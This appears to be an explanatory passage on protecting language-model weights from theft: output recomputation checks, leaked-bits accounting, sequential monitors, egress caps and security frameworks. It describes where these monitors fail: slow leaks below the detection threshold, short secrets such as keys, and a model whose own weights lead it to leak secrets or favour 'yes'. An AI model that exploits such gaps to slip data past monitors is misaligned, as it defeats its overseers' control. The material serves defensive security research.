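The prompt, the weights and the random numbers used for sampling almost completely determine a language model's next token. A second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether the token matches. Someone who has tampered with the first server could otherwise choose among thousands of tokens, but nearly always only one will pass this check.

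The number of acceptable tokens doesn't shrink quite to one, because chips round their sums and the result depends on the order in which they add the numbers. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, this left more than one acceptable token at about 2% of positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of those positions and one everywhere else, the average is 0.02 × log₂ 2, or 0.02 bits per token, which is the last row of the table above. That estimate assumes an adversary can't find prompts with more of these positions, and Rinberg and colleagues say nobody yet knows how common such prompts are.

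Their measured count is more cautious. The checker sorts tokens into three classes and charges each one for the alternatives it would have accepted:

- a token that fits the calculation costs the logarithm of the number of tokens that would also have fitted, usually zero;
- a token that doesn't fit but is among the model's top few choices costs 3 bits if "few" means eight;
- any other token costs the full 16 or 17 bits.

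For the largest of the four open-weight models tested, with 30 billion parameters, the amounts for each token added up to less than 0.5% of the raw size. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take an estimated 200 days or more, instead of about one.

Checking a response takes less compute than writing one, since the trusted server can process the whole response in one pass. The server can also check a random sample, as long as nobody can predict which responses it will pick, but this only gives a chance of catching the adversary afterwards. The lower count becomes a hard cap only if the server approves every response before it leaves.

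The method relies on an honest checker, a log that nobody can alter, and the absence of other channels such as timing. It protects only against someone who has tampered with the server. If the model's own weights lead it to give away secrets or favour "yes", the trusted server will reproduce the same answer and approve it.

### Adding up weak evidence

A single mismatch proves little, because honest servers also produce mismatches. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest responses, depending on the model. An alarm that went off at the first token in the most suspicious class flagged at least 98% of honest streams within 250 responses.

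Their monitor keeps a running score instead. The score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by a factor after each response. Suppose a certain kind of mismatch occurs in at most 10% of honest responses. The monitor might multiply the score by 2.8 when the mismatch occurs and by 0.8 when it doesn't. For an honest server, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If tampering raises the mismatch rate to 40%, the score typically passes 200 after about 19 responses.

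By a theorem about such scores, an honest server has at most a one-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Like a privacy odometer, the score is valid whenever someone checks it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the total risk of a false alarm at 1%, allowing for errors in the estimated honest rates.

The monitor detected test leaks of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It failed to detect some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 responses, including one of 0.03 bits. In the illustration, copying the weights at that rate would take about 267 days, but copying a 128-bit key would take nine responses.

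### What developers have adopted

In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which are limits on outgoing traffic. They were among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic said that unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft, and that it expects to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who has broken into its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

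The caps on outgoing data were still in place in 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report, lists them among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't judge how tight the caps are. The protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown attack methods, and according to Anthropic, no leading developer can stop those attackers.

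Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that, as of 19 October 2026, the company has a prototype running on its live service that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company also signs all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless glitch, and plans to run models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap doesn't say that the prototype blocks outputs or lowers the egress limit, so the 200-fold gain remains a research result.

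The most widely used framework for securing model weights is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which describes five security levels and recommends measures for each. Level three should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four should stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and level five should stop most of those states' top-priority operations. Rinberg and colleagues propose output checking as a step from level three to level four. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 distinct routes of attack, and a data cap covers only some of them. A cap works only if every copy of the weights is behind a metered connection. This is feasible because, as RAND notes, developers can keep weights on a few secured servers.

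### Messages that are small and valuable

Research ideas, unlike model weights, are small enough to leak under any cap on outgoing data that lets a service operate. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can pass on a technique that improves AI systems.

Even ten bits can be useful, since they are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model write ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt at a problem and a stronger model answer them. On geometry problems that only stronger models had solved, the small model then got 37% right. It got 28% right when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from the extra thinking. On algebra, the stronger model's answers added nothing.

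The ballot assistant's million answers contain at most a million bits, an eight-millionth of the size of the weights, so a cap designed to protect the weights would not block them. Measuring their entropy wouldn't help either, because bias makes each answer slightly more predictable and so lowers its entropy. An assistant that says "yes" with probability 0.501 has an entropy of 0.999997 bits per answer, and one that always says "yes" has none.

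To protect the vote, the operator would have to cap the adversary's choice at less than a few bits for the whole deployment. With one bit, the adversary could choose between two sets of a million answers drawn from the reference, which raises the chance of a "yes" majority from 50% to 75%. With three bits, it could choose among eight sets, which raises the chance to 99.6%.
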